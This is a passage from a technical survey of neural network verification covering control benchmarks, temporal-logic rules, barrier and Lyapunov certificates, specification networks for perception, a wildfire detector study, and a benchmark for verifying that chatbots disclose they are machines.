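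TORA is a cart on a spring with a weight on a rotating arm, and the controller turns the arm to damp the cart's motion. One of its three controllers must keep the cart's position, the arm's angle and both velocities between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved this in 3 seconds after splitting the starting states into 12 parts, while JuliaReach needed 240 parts and 66 seconds. The other two controllers must bring the cart into a small target region within five seconds. All four tools proved that both do, and JuliaReach took about a tenth of a second for each because it did not have to split the starting states.

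Several proofs depended on the size of the starting set. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the official set, in which six quantities vary by up to 0.4 either way, but succeeded when they varied by up to 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume. CORA's proof for CartPole covers 40% of the range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the official set. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds.

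Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. For the navigation robot, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one with ordinary training.

### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

Work on VerticalCAS, the relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents, comes closer to addressing whether aircraft stay apart when the pilot follows the advice. VerticalCAS has nine ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory, with 100 hidden units each. Once per second, the system picks the advisory with the highest score, and the pilot responds by accelerating vertically.

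In the benchmark, the intruder flies 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. After each of the next ten seconds, the two altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet. Most advisories leave the pilot three possible accelerations, so up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences are possible. The rule covers all of them, but the tools assume that the pilot either always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

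| Descent rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which covered only the middle acceleration, agrees on its four.

The networks are not to blame for the failures at the two fastest descents. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and pulls up this hard at once. After two seconds the separation is

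129 − 51 + 21.5 = 99.5 feet,

which already breaks the rule. At 28.5 feet per second it is 93.5 feet. No advisory could have prevented this, so the counterexamples reveal a requirement that no controller can meet from these starting states.

At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on how hard the pilot pulls up. If the system advises against descending, starting in the first second, a pilot who pulls up at a quarter of gravity is 97.7 feet above the intruder after three seconds. A pilot who pulls up at seven twenty-fourths of gravity, the middle option, is 103.8 feet above it.

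A proof for the closest-approach strategy does not automatically cover every sequence either. The pilot's acceleration affects which advisory comes next, so a slightly stronger response now could lead to a weaker advisory later. To prove the full rule, a tool would have to follow all the possible accelerations at once.

### Rules without a deadline

Hosseini and colleagues cover all of LTL, not just rules with fixed deadlines. Their agents can have memory. A recurrent network passes internal values from each step to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has seen so far. Several agents can act in the same environment, and the system model can allow several possible next states, for example because of wind.

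When every part of the loop is piecewise linear, a complete procedure exists for rules with a deadline, because a mixed-integer program can describe all the steps exactly. For rules without a deadline, no algorithm can settle every case in such a loop, but the methods in this table can solve some.

| Rule | A proof needs | A refutation needs |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | an invariant on which φ holds | a finite path that breaks φ |
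| eventually φ | φ on every path within a fixed number of steps | a lasso, or an invariant on which φ never holds |

A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state without φ ever having been true. The whole state must match, including the network's memory. The system can then repeat the loop forever, so φ need never come true.

Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant in two ways, and both would fail on the two-car example. The first search starts with the initial states and adds every state reachable from them until nothing new appears. For the two cars, it adds [11, 12], [10.5, 11], [10.25, 10.5] and so on. The gaps keep getting closer to 10, so the search never ends. The second search starts with all conceivable states and applies the system repeatedly until all that remain obey the rule. If the smallest conceivable gap is zero, the lower limit rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on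 but never reaches 10. Both searches would return "unknown", although a person can find the invariant d ≥ 10 at once. With the slightly weaker rule "always d ≥ 9.9", the second search succeeds after seven steps.

The experiments used standard simulated control tasks and recurrent networks with one or two layers of 8 to 32 units. In one task, a cart must keep a pole upright forever. The two-layer network with 16 units per layer satisfied this rule at all four angle limits, and the proofs were easy. The one-layer network with 16 units failed at every limit, and the one with 32 units was much harder to prove or disprove. For a pendulum that must eventually swing upright, the search went up to 20 steps, and bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

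The lunar lander task allows a comparison with earlier methods. The rule limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps, and the network has two layers of 32 units. At five steps, the oldest method took more than two hours and the new one less than a minute. At ten steps, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds, while the best earlier one took 1,392 to 2,241. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, but these times show a speedup of about four times.

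They also tested nested rules, which require one agent in a group of two or four to keep returning to a landmark, or to reach one and stay there. These rules had bounds of at most nine steps, and run time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The equations for these tasks contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise linear approximations. A proof that a pole stays upright forever therefore applies to the approximate equations. It holds for the original equations only if the approximation includes a bound on its error.

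### Temporal logic without a closed-loop proof

A paper can use temporal logic without verifying a controller over time. Choi and colleagues use STL to find the starting states from which a vehicle could complete a mission, given the best control inputs. This establishes what the vehicle can do, whereas verification establishes what a given controller will do.

Two goals that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. Suppose a vehicle must visit A and B within ten minutes, and A is six minutes to the west and B is six minutes to the east. It can reach either in time, but not both. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the feasible starting states for every order of visits, of which there are 120 for five destinations, and combine the results.

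Because the exact calculation is slow, a neural network is trained to approximate it. The training loss includes an extra penalty for classifying an infeasible state as feasible. Like other training penalties, this gives no certificate that the network will avoid that error.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), also introduces LTL and writes a rule with the "always" operator. However, each query covers a single step from a camera image to a steering value, so "always" ranges over a set of images, not over time. One rule requires a steering value between −0.4 and −0.1 for every image in a set assigned to that range. A car that always steers at −0.1 satisfies this rule but leaves the road in a bend that needs −0.4. Parameshwaran and Wang name reachability analysis with a model of the vehicle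 as future work.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Engineers often describe an invariant with a function of the state. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every forbidden state. If B is at most zero now, it must also be at most zero after the next step. These conditions ensure that the system never reaches a forbidden state. For the two cars, B(d) = 10 − d works, and the last condition is the one-step check from before.

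A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at its target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. For the two cars, V(d) = |d − 10| has these properties. When the gap is at most 12 metres, each step halves V, and when it is larger, each step lowers V by one. The gap therefore approaches 10 metres from any starting point. With further technical conditions, such a function also proves stability for more complicated systems.

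The Lyapunov function V proves that the gap approaches 10 metres, but not that it stays safe. If the gap starts between 12 and 13 metres, V starts at 3 or less and never rises, which still allows any gap between 7 and 13 metres. The barrier certificate proves that the gap never falls below 10 metres.

For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as B or V. To check the required conditions, they join the controller, the system model and this certificate network into one network that computes, for example, how much V changes in one step. A verifier then proves that the change is negative throughout a region. This turns a statement about unlimited time into an ordinary query about one step, which a tool from VNN-COMP can process.

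The 2025 competition included two benchmarks of this kind. LSNC-ReLU has a controller that stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and cersyve contains neural certificates for several control systems. Kaulen and colleagues report that LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters and six inputs, and that cersyve has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, so both are much smaller than the image classifiers. According to the tools' own lists, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT attempted LSNC-ReLU, while five of the seven tools attempted cersyve. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that a new way of discarding parts of the input region cut both the problem size and the run time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

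Each query in LSNC-ReLU covers a ring of states,

c₁ < V(x) < c₂,

with limits that a script picks at random. Leaving out the centre makes sense, because V is almost zero there and can fall only by tiny amounts, which rounding errors may hide. But random rings need not cover the whole region around the target, so a tool could prove every query in the benchmark without having proved that the quadrotor is stable. A complete proof would need rings without gaps between them, and a separate check that the quadrotor cannot jump out of the small region in the middle.

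### How far the proofs depend on the system model

All these proofs concern a model, and a real car or aircraft may behave differently. In the example with two cars, a small error in the model is enough to break the rule. If the gap shrinks by 1.1 metres per step instead of 1, it settles at 9.8 metres. Starting from 12 metres, it falls to 10.9, 10.35, 10.075 and then 9.94, so the rule fails at step four even though the proof for the original model was correct.

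The competitions contain similar cases. For the single pendulum, three tools proved the requirement for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax, which assumes continuous control, found a path that enters the required range too late. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different systems. LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor, so even a complete stability proof would apply only to the system modelled by that network.

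The objection is correct, but it applies equally to testing in a simulator, which uses the same kind of model. Tests on a real road avoid the problem but cover far fewer situations than a proof.

A proof can also allow for errors in the model. The one-step argument for the two cars works for any shrinkage of up to 1 metre, even if the amount changes from step to step. If each step of the model may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres either way, then while the gap is 12 metres or less, V after a step is at most half its old value plus 0.1. V therefore still falls whenever it is above 0.2, and the gap still settles within about 0.2 metres of the target. The unicycle benchmark contains a small bounded error of this kind, and Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car on a straight road allows for a changing wind.

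Wider error limits make the proof apply to more real systems, but they also make the rule harder to prove, and if the limits are wide enough, the rule becomes false. With a possible shrinkage of 1.1 metres, no verifier can prove "always d ≥ 10" for this controller. Engineers then have to improve the controller, measure the system more precisely or accept a weaker rule.

Once the assumption is explicit, the car can check it while driving. Suppose the gap is 11 metres when the sensors first detect that it is shrinking by 1.1 metres per step. The certificate no longer applies, but the next gaps will be 10.4, 10.1 and 9.95 metres, so a backup brake has two steps to act before the car breaks the rule.

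## Stop signs and rules about what an image shows

A query can include the distance in the rule that one car must stay ten metres behind another, because a distance is a number. But the rule "if the image shows a stop sign, the car must brake" refers to a stop sign, while the network receives only pixel values.

An engineer could try to define by hand when an image shows a stop sign, starting with "at least 200 pixels are red". A red lorry meets this condition, and a stop sign at dusk may not. Requiring the red pixels to form an octagon excludes the lorry, but it also excludes a sign photographed at an angle or partly hidden by a branch. The octagon can also be any size and appear anywhere in the image. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) argues that anyone who could describe every stop sign in this way would not need machine learning, because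 the description would already work as a detector.

A trained detector is such a description, a formula over pixels with thousands of weights. Xie and colleagues propose using one, although nobody can read the formula and it is sometimes wrong.

### A detector in place of a definition

They call the detector a specification network. Suppose the network f steers the car and chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate", while a second network g answers "yes" or "no" to whether an image shows a stop sign. The rule becomes

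for all x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Both networks receive the same image x. In a counterexample, g scores "yes" above "no", and f scores some other command at least as high as "decelerate". These are linear comparisons between outputs, like those for ACAS Xu, so only the second network is new. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in one query, but in 2022 the verifier Marabou accepted only one, so Xie and colleagues had to extend it. The solver handles the network being checked and the one that stands for the concept in the same way.

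### The experiments of 2022

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, using ten classes of each:

- P1: if g recognises class c, then f must answer c.
- P2: if the image resembles the training data, then f must be confident.
- P3: the outputs of f and g must never differ by more than ε.

For P2, g is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. Autoencoders usually reconstruct the kinds of image they were trained on well and other kinds badly, so a small difference between the image and its reconstruction suggests that the image resembles the training data.

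| Property | Images | Hidden units in f | Hidden units in g | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | digits | 30 | 30 | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout |
| P1 | traffic signs | 36 | 15 | 50 | all proved |
| P2 | digits | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | counterexamples |
| P2 | traffic signs | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | counterexamples |
| P3 | digits | 60 | 60 | 50 | counterexamples |
| P3 | traffic signs | 105 | 105 | 50 | counterexamples |

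The networks were tiny even for 2022. The researchers shrank the traffic sign images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep the queries manageable, and ran everything on a laptop processor with a 30-minute limit per query. They wanted to show that existing verifiers could handle such rules, not to test how far the method scales.

Xie and colleagues believe that the traffic-sign networks satisfied P1 because the images had such a low resolution. Another possible explanation is that the specification network g never outputs "yes", in which case the rule holds automatically. A detector for one type of sign among 43 can end up like this because "no" is the right answer for most training images. Without this explanation, the result would be surprising. P1 sets no condition on the image, so it covers every combination of 256 pixel values, including static, and fifty pairs of separately trained networks would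 have to agree on all of them. A query for any image on which g outputs "yes" would test this explanation, but Xie and colleagues report neither this check nor the accuracy of their specification networks.

P2 shows that a formula may not match the rule it is supposed to express. In words, P2 requires f to classify familiar images correctly and with high confidence. The formula requires only that f be confident whenever it outputs c, so a network that confidently classifies every 3 as an 8 can satisfy it.

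Xie and colleagues judge the counterexamples found with the autoencoder to be far more meaningful than those found without it. Without the autoencoder, Marabou mostly returned random noise, and they could not find one counterexample that looked close to a real digit. Meaningful counterexamples matter to developers who want to know what to fix.

### What happens when the detector is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves the stop-sign rule, and g misses 2% of real stop signs. Of 10,000 stop signs the car passes, the proof covers 9,800. The car may still brake at the other 200, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

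The car therefore ignores at most 2% of signs. But finding the 2% figure required running g on labelled pictures of stop signs. Running f on the same pictures would have measured the car's failures directly, so for average performance on pictures like these, the proof adds nothing to an ordinary test.

It does help against deliberate attacks, because someone who wants the car to ignore a sign must find an alteration that fools both networks. It also lets people divide the work. A regulator could measure g once on a million pictures, and each manufacturer could then prove the rule for its own network without access to those pictures.

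The detector g can also report a stop sign where there is none. If it classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the verifier counts a car that correctly drives on as a counterexample. To pass, the manufacturer would have to train the car to brake for balloons, so the rule penalises any network that is more accurate than the detector in its specification.

Adjusting the detector g reduces one error but increases the other. If g requires stronger evidence to answer "yes", it accepts fewer balloons, but more signs are not covered by the rule. The rule also becomes easier to prove, so a manufacturer allowed to choose its own specification network has an incentive to choose one that rarely answers "yes".

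Xie and colleagues say that adequate specification networks are essential, and they suggest three ways to get them. To avoid systematic errors, developers can train them on different data from that used for the network under test, preferably with a different architecture. Researchers and companies can share them in public repositories. Regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV can issue them as references.

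The third suggestion is the strongest, because it removes the manufacturer's incentive and makes it worthwhile to test one detector very thoroughly. Using separate training data helps less than it seems to. If neither dataset contains signs covered in snow, both networks may miss them, and the proof will succeed because g does not detect the sign. A review of the paper, appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describes defining, training and verifying these reference networks as a challenge of its own.

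One could also add the autoencoder to the stop-sign rule, so that f has to brake only if g outputs "yes" and the autoencoder reproduces the image well. This would remove counterexamples that are pure static, but it would also exclude real signs that the autoencoder reproduces badly, for example in unusual light. If it excludes 3% of signs and g misses 2%, the rule leaves out up to 5% of signs.

### Perception combined with probabilistic logic

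Marabou's running time limits how large the two networks can be. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image just to check the robustness of a small convolutional network for digits. The paper instead uses bound propagation, which is incomplete but much faster, and applies it to systems that reason with probabilities.

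Their driving example has two networks that look at the same dashcam image. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other divides its probability between "brake" and "accelerate". The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The car obeys if it brakes, or if it accelerates and the road is clear, so the probability that the rule holds is

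p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front)).

If the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724. For longer rules, a compiler converts the logical formula into a graph of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Manginas and colleagues attach this graph to the networks' outputs to form one large network that standard tools can read. The verifier has to prove that the final probability stays above 0.5 for every image near a given frame.

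Computing the exact range of that probability can be slow even when the range of each network output is known. The extremes always occur where every output is at one end of its range, so n outputs can require checking 2^n combinations. Interval bounds avoid this search and prove robustness almost as often. In a test where the system added five handwritten digits, interval bounds proved robustness for 76.7% of the sums, compared with 78.3% for an exact calculation.

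For the driving rule, Manginas and colleagues used real colour dashcam footage at 240 × 320 pixels and selected only frames in which the car obeyed the rule. The detector was right on 97.2% of test frames and the action network on 96.3%.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Frames with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

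Verifying each frame took less than a tenth of a second. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest change in the table is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary digital image can store. The verifier found no proof for any frame with changes of that size. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks for verification would allow substantially larger changes.

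The rule also compares the car's action with what the car's own detector reports. Suppose a small alteration hides a red light, and the detector gives a probability of 0.05 to the red light and 0.05 to a car in front. If the car now accelerates with probability 0.9, the rule holds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.95 · 0.95, or about 0.91, so the car passes the check even though it runs the red light. A separate proof that the detector still reports the light throughout the neighbourhood would rule out this failure near each frame, but it would have to rely on a human label for the frame, as a robustness certificate does.

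### Images from a generator

One can restrict the input to images from a generative model instead of using a detector to decide which images count. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, and the verifier checks the network under test for every setting of those numbers. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark LinearizeNN already used a generator in this way. For stop signs, the verifier would search for settings where the generator draws a stop sign and the car drives on.

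Kaulen and colleagues include the designers' description of the cGAN benchmark from the yearly competition. A generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and its estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but the query has only five inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each settled all 21 cases, proving 9 and finding counterexamples for 12.

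A counterexample here does not show which network is wrong. If the generator should draw a vehicle at ten metres and the second network estimates twelve, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle too far away. Someone has to look at the image, and 32 × 32 pixels may be too few to tell. The two networks were also trained together, with the second learning to evaluate the first one's images, so a proof may succeed only because both make the same error about how a vehicle looks at ten metres.

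Another benchmark covers distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Its generator produces slanted versions of a picture of a handwritten digit, and the classifier must classify all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each proved 65 of the 72 cases and refuted the other seven. The networks have 792 inputs, 784 of which hold the fixed picture, so presumably only eight numbers vary. These certificates cover a much more natural change than independent noise on every pixel, but each applies to only one digit written by one person.

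Using few inputs makes these queries manageable but limits what a proof covers. A generator with five inputs can produce at most a five-dimensional set of pictures, whereas a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 values. A real photograph has sensor noise and will almost never match any of the generator's pictures exactly, so strictly speaking the proof covers hardly any photographs. A specification network does better because it can accept real photographs as they are.

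One remedy is to also let every pixel of the generated picture vary by a small amount. The certificate then covers every photograph within that distance of some generated picture, and developers can use a sample to estimate the share of photographs it covers. But the query now has more than a thousand free inputs instead of five. Such a small tolerance also doesn't help with scenes that the generator never learned to draw. If its training pictures contained no motorcycles, a proof for every setting leaves motorcycles out, and the verdict doesn't show this.

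### A wildfire detector

For some concepts, the generator can come from physics. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a project between the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems, studied an airborne system that looks for wildfires with infrared cameras. The system has to find fires early and from far away, when a fire fills less than one pixel. At that size, the fire's appearance depends almost entirely on how the camera's optics spread a point of light, which the manufacturer can calculate. So a young fire, unlike a stop sign, can be described by something close to a formula over pixels, namely a background plus a small blurred spot.

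The system's first network marks suspicious regions in the video. The second receives a 25 × 25 pixel crop from two consecutive frames and returns a score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Refaeli and colleagues verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. They took 2,011 real fire-free backgrounds from recorded flights and added an artificial fire to the later frame of each.

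The first property is that making a fire brighter must not lower the score. For a background b and a fire pattern t, the query compares the score at brightness s with the score at the original brightness:

f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for all s from 1 to 2.

The researchers put a linear layer that computes b + s·t in front of the network, so that s is the only remaining input. They calculate the right-hand side beforehand as a fixed number. This is weaker than monotonicity because one of the two inputs is fixed, as with the aircraft components in the Collins benchmark.

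The second property requires the system to detect the fire whatever the exact blur. Four numbers vary: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, its intensity, and a blur parameter that differs slightly between cameras. They determine a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the score must stay at or above the alert threshold for every combination. Verifiers could not process the manufacturer's blur function, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it. They placed this network before the detector, with a layer between the two that inserts the patch into the background.

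The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on both properties. The study reports 1,698 blur queries in one place and 2,011 in another, and the results add up to 2,011.

| | Brighter fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Free inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | one processor | one graphics card |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Undecided | none | 1,251 (62%) |
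| Average time for a proof | 3.9 minutes | 2.2 hours |

Every brightness query finished within five minutes, while most blur queries were still undecided after four hours. The study's average of 36 minutes for all blur queries seems to count the undecided ones as zero. Counting them as four hours each raises the average to about three hours.

Much of the difference comes from the number of free inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of pieces a verifier may have to check. The blur query also contains a second network, whose 256 hidden units add to the cases the verifier may have to split. The proofs account for the long run times, since finding a blur counterexample took only 44 seconds on average.

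The 877 brightness counterexamples may include minute drops in the score, because the two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1 and any drop there counts as a violation. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the drops were. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.98 would still trigger an alert, whereas one that falls below the alert threshold would mean a missed fire. The blur property is more directly relevant to safety because it uses that threshold. Each of its 212 counterexamples describes a planted fire that the second network would miss, provided the imitation of the blur is accurate enough. The developers now examine the counterexamples for common causes, such as particular background textures, and use them to choose new training data.

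The blur certificates also depend on how accurately the blur network imitates blur. Its errors on held-out samples were below the camera's noise level, which Refaeli and colleagues consider negligible, but these tests don't prove that the errors are always that small. They plan to verify the blur network too. Until then, they could let each of the 25 pixels in the patch vary by the noise level. This would cover errors of that size, but it would add 25 inputs to a query that already times out in most cases.

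Each certificate also applies to only one recorded background, and the next flight will produce new backgrounds. The first network has no certificate of either kind, and any fire it misses never reaches the network that Refaeli and colleagues verified.

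## Chatbots and rules about what a text means

Lawmakers want chatbots to say they are machines when asked. Like the stop-sign rule, this one depends on a concept that nobody can define in terms of the network's inputs. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give example questions such as "Are you a Robot?", "Am i texting to a real human?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?", and point out that a chatbot would in theory have to recognise every such question to comply.

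Text is also difficult to verify because sentences, unlike images, don't form a continuous range that a verifier can search. A verifier can let every pixel of a photograph vary slightly, and each point in the resulting box is still a picture, but no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robin?"

### The safeNLP benchmark

safeNLP, a benchmark in the yearly competition, avoids this difficulty by testing a classifier that receives numbers instead of words. Kaulen and colleagues include its designers' description. The benchmark uses two collections of sentences, one with questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one with medical queries. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the designers create a query in four steps:

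- They generate paraphrases by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the whole sentence.
- They pass each paraphrase to Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. In safeNLP, each embedding has 30 numbers.
- They find the lowest and highest value of each number, which gives the smallest box that contains all the paraphrases.
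- They ask the verifier whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The classifier has 128 hidden ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters, and the designers trained it to resist attacks inside these boxes. They selected 1,080 queries at random and allowed 20 seconds for each. The table shows some of the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Wrong answers | Undecided |
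|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | 31 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 185 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 257 |

The two leading tools settled every query, and the property holds for 418 boxes (39%) and fails for 662 (61%). The counterexamples are easy to find, since SuperSimple's basic search found all 662. Proofs are harder, and SuperSimple's bound propagation without splitting proved the property for only 161 of the 418 boxes where it holds.

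The wrong answers show that relying on one tool is risky. In 2025, NeuralSAT settled 1,070 queries without a penalty. SobolBox, which only samples, reported 795 proofs that year, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all but 433 queries, so at least 362 of SobolBox's claimed proofs conflict with a reported counterexample.

### What lies inside a box of embeddings

A box contains far more than the paraphrases that define it. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and three paraphrases were at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1). The box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second, so it would include the corner (0.2, 0.1), which is not close to any of the three paraphrases. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and a few dozen paraphrases can be near only a tiny fraction of them.

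Casadio and colleagues write that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. They call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap, a term that Daggitt and colleagues use for a different problem. Because of this mismatch, a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, so the 662 counterexamples do not show that the classifier misses 662 questions. Similarly, a proof covers infinitely many points but perhaps few of the questions people will type.

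Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Boxes built from paraphrases were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than cubes of a fixed size around single sentences, because of both their size and their shape. Rotating the box can make it fit the paraphrases more closely. The ideal shape would be the smallest convex set around them, but computing it exactly takes too long in so many dimensions.

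Some real sentences inside a box may also have the wrong meaning. Vicuna rephrased the original sentence "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the listener is a machine. If the box contains this sentence, a proof guarantees that the classifier will label it wrongly.

safeNLP would not reveal a classifier that overreacts, because every query requires the same label. A classifier that treats all text as a question about robots would pass every robot query, but a chatbot that relied on it would answer a request for a cake recipe by announcing that it is a machine.

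The proofs also start from the 30 numbers and don't cover Sentence-BERT, which computes them. A new paraphrase has a guarantee only if its embedding falls inside a verified box. The chatbot's software could check this for each incoming question by comparing 30 numbers with their limits, which takes almost no time. The check would identify the questions that have no guarantee.

The benchmark does not cover the chatbot's reply. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. If the filter makes the software send a fixed sentence such as "I am a chatbot", engineers can verify the remaining step like any other program. If the filter only adds an instruction to the language model's input, engineers would still have to prove that the model follows it.

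### Bounds on small transformers

To prove the disclosure rule for the language model itself, a verifier would need bounds on the values a transformer computes. Transformers use attention, which replaces the values for each word with a weighted average of values for other words, and the weights depend on the text. Suppose two words both have the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so the average is exactly 10. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, without using the fact that they add up to 1, and gives a range from 8 to 12. Later layers start from that range and usually widen it.

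The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters but are already difficult to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in 123 of 200 cases and Vibecheck in 111. A newcomer, ACT, reported all 200 as robust and won this benchmark without a penalty. This is weak evidence that its results are correct, because the benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

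A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times the size of these transformers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies memory as one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard bound propagation keeps the weights and the bound coefficients on a single graphics processor, which took about 27 gigabytes for a simple network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units.

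Dividing both the weights and the calculation between two processors halved memory use, but the bounds became looser in deeper networks. For a six-layer network, they were off by more than 700, which made them sound but useless. A second method stores the weights in parts across the two processors and reassembles them one layer at a time. It left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to numbers that the verifier adjusts for each unit, so spreading out the weights helps less.

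A bound on a transformer guarantees that its output scores stay within a range when each input value varies within a set range. A chatbot produces its reply one word piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Even a proof covering all these steps would need a formula that separates replies in which the chatbot admits to being a machine from replies in which it doesn't, and more memory would not provide that formula.

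### Statistical certificates from a knowledge graph

A weaker guarantee is possible for models of any size. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose that an agent understands a subject if it answers enough questions from a defined range correctly and avoids ridiculous answers. It may get some questions wrong or say that it doesn't know. A large range has too many questions to ask them all, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a random sample and calculate confidence bounds.

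*Lumos* (2025) applies this approach to language models. One of its examples uses PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph that links drugs to diseases. A program picks a drug at random, then a disease it treats and one for which it is contraindicated, meaning that patients with that disease should not take it. Given background information and four options in random order, the language model must choose the drug that treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second. The program also takes the three wrong options from the graph, excluding drugs that would be correct. Because the question is built from the graph, no doctor is needed to identify the right answer.

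The certificate is a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. If a model answers 230 of 250 random questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 95%. The method needs no access to the model's weights and makes no assumptions about how the model works.

The guarantee applies to the average over questions drawn the same way as the test questions. Suppose the program picks every drug equally often, but half of all patients ask about the most common 1% of drugs. A model that gets only those drugs wrong loses one percentage point on the test but gives half of the patients wrong answers.

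Turning the graph into English questions can also introduce errors. If PrimeKG lacks a link between a drug and a disease it treats, one of the "wrong" answers may be right, and the test will penalise a model for choosing it. The word "treats" can also leave out conditions such as the dose or the patient's age. Unlike these questions, patients don't give a chatbot four options, one of which must be correct. A model that guesses would get about a quarter of the test questions right.

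### Bounds on the probability of a reply

Language models usually choose each word piece partly at random, so the same question can get a good reply once and a bad one the next time. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes sound bounds on the probability that the reply to a given prompt satisfies a property. The verifier explores the possible beginnings of a reply as a tree and tracks those it has not yet settled.

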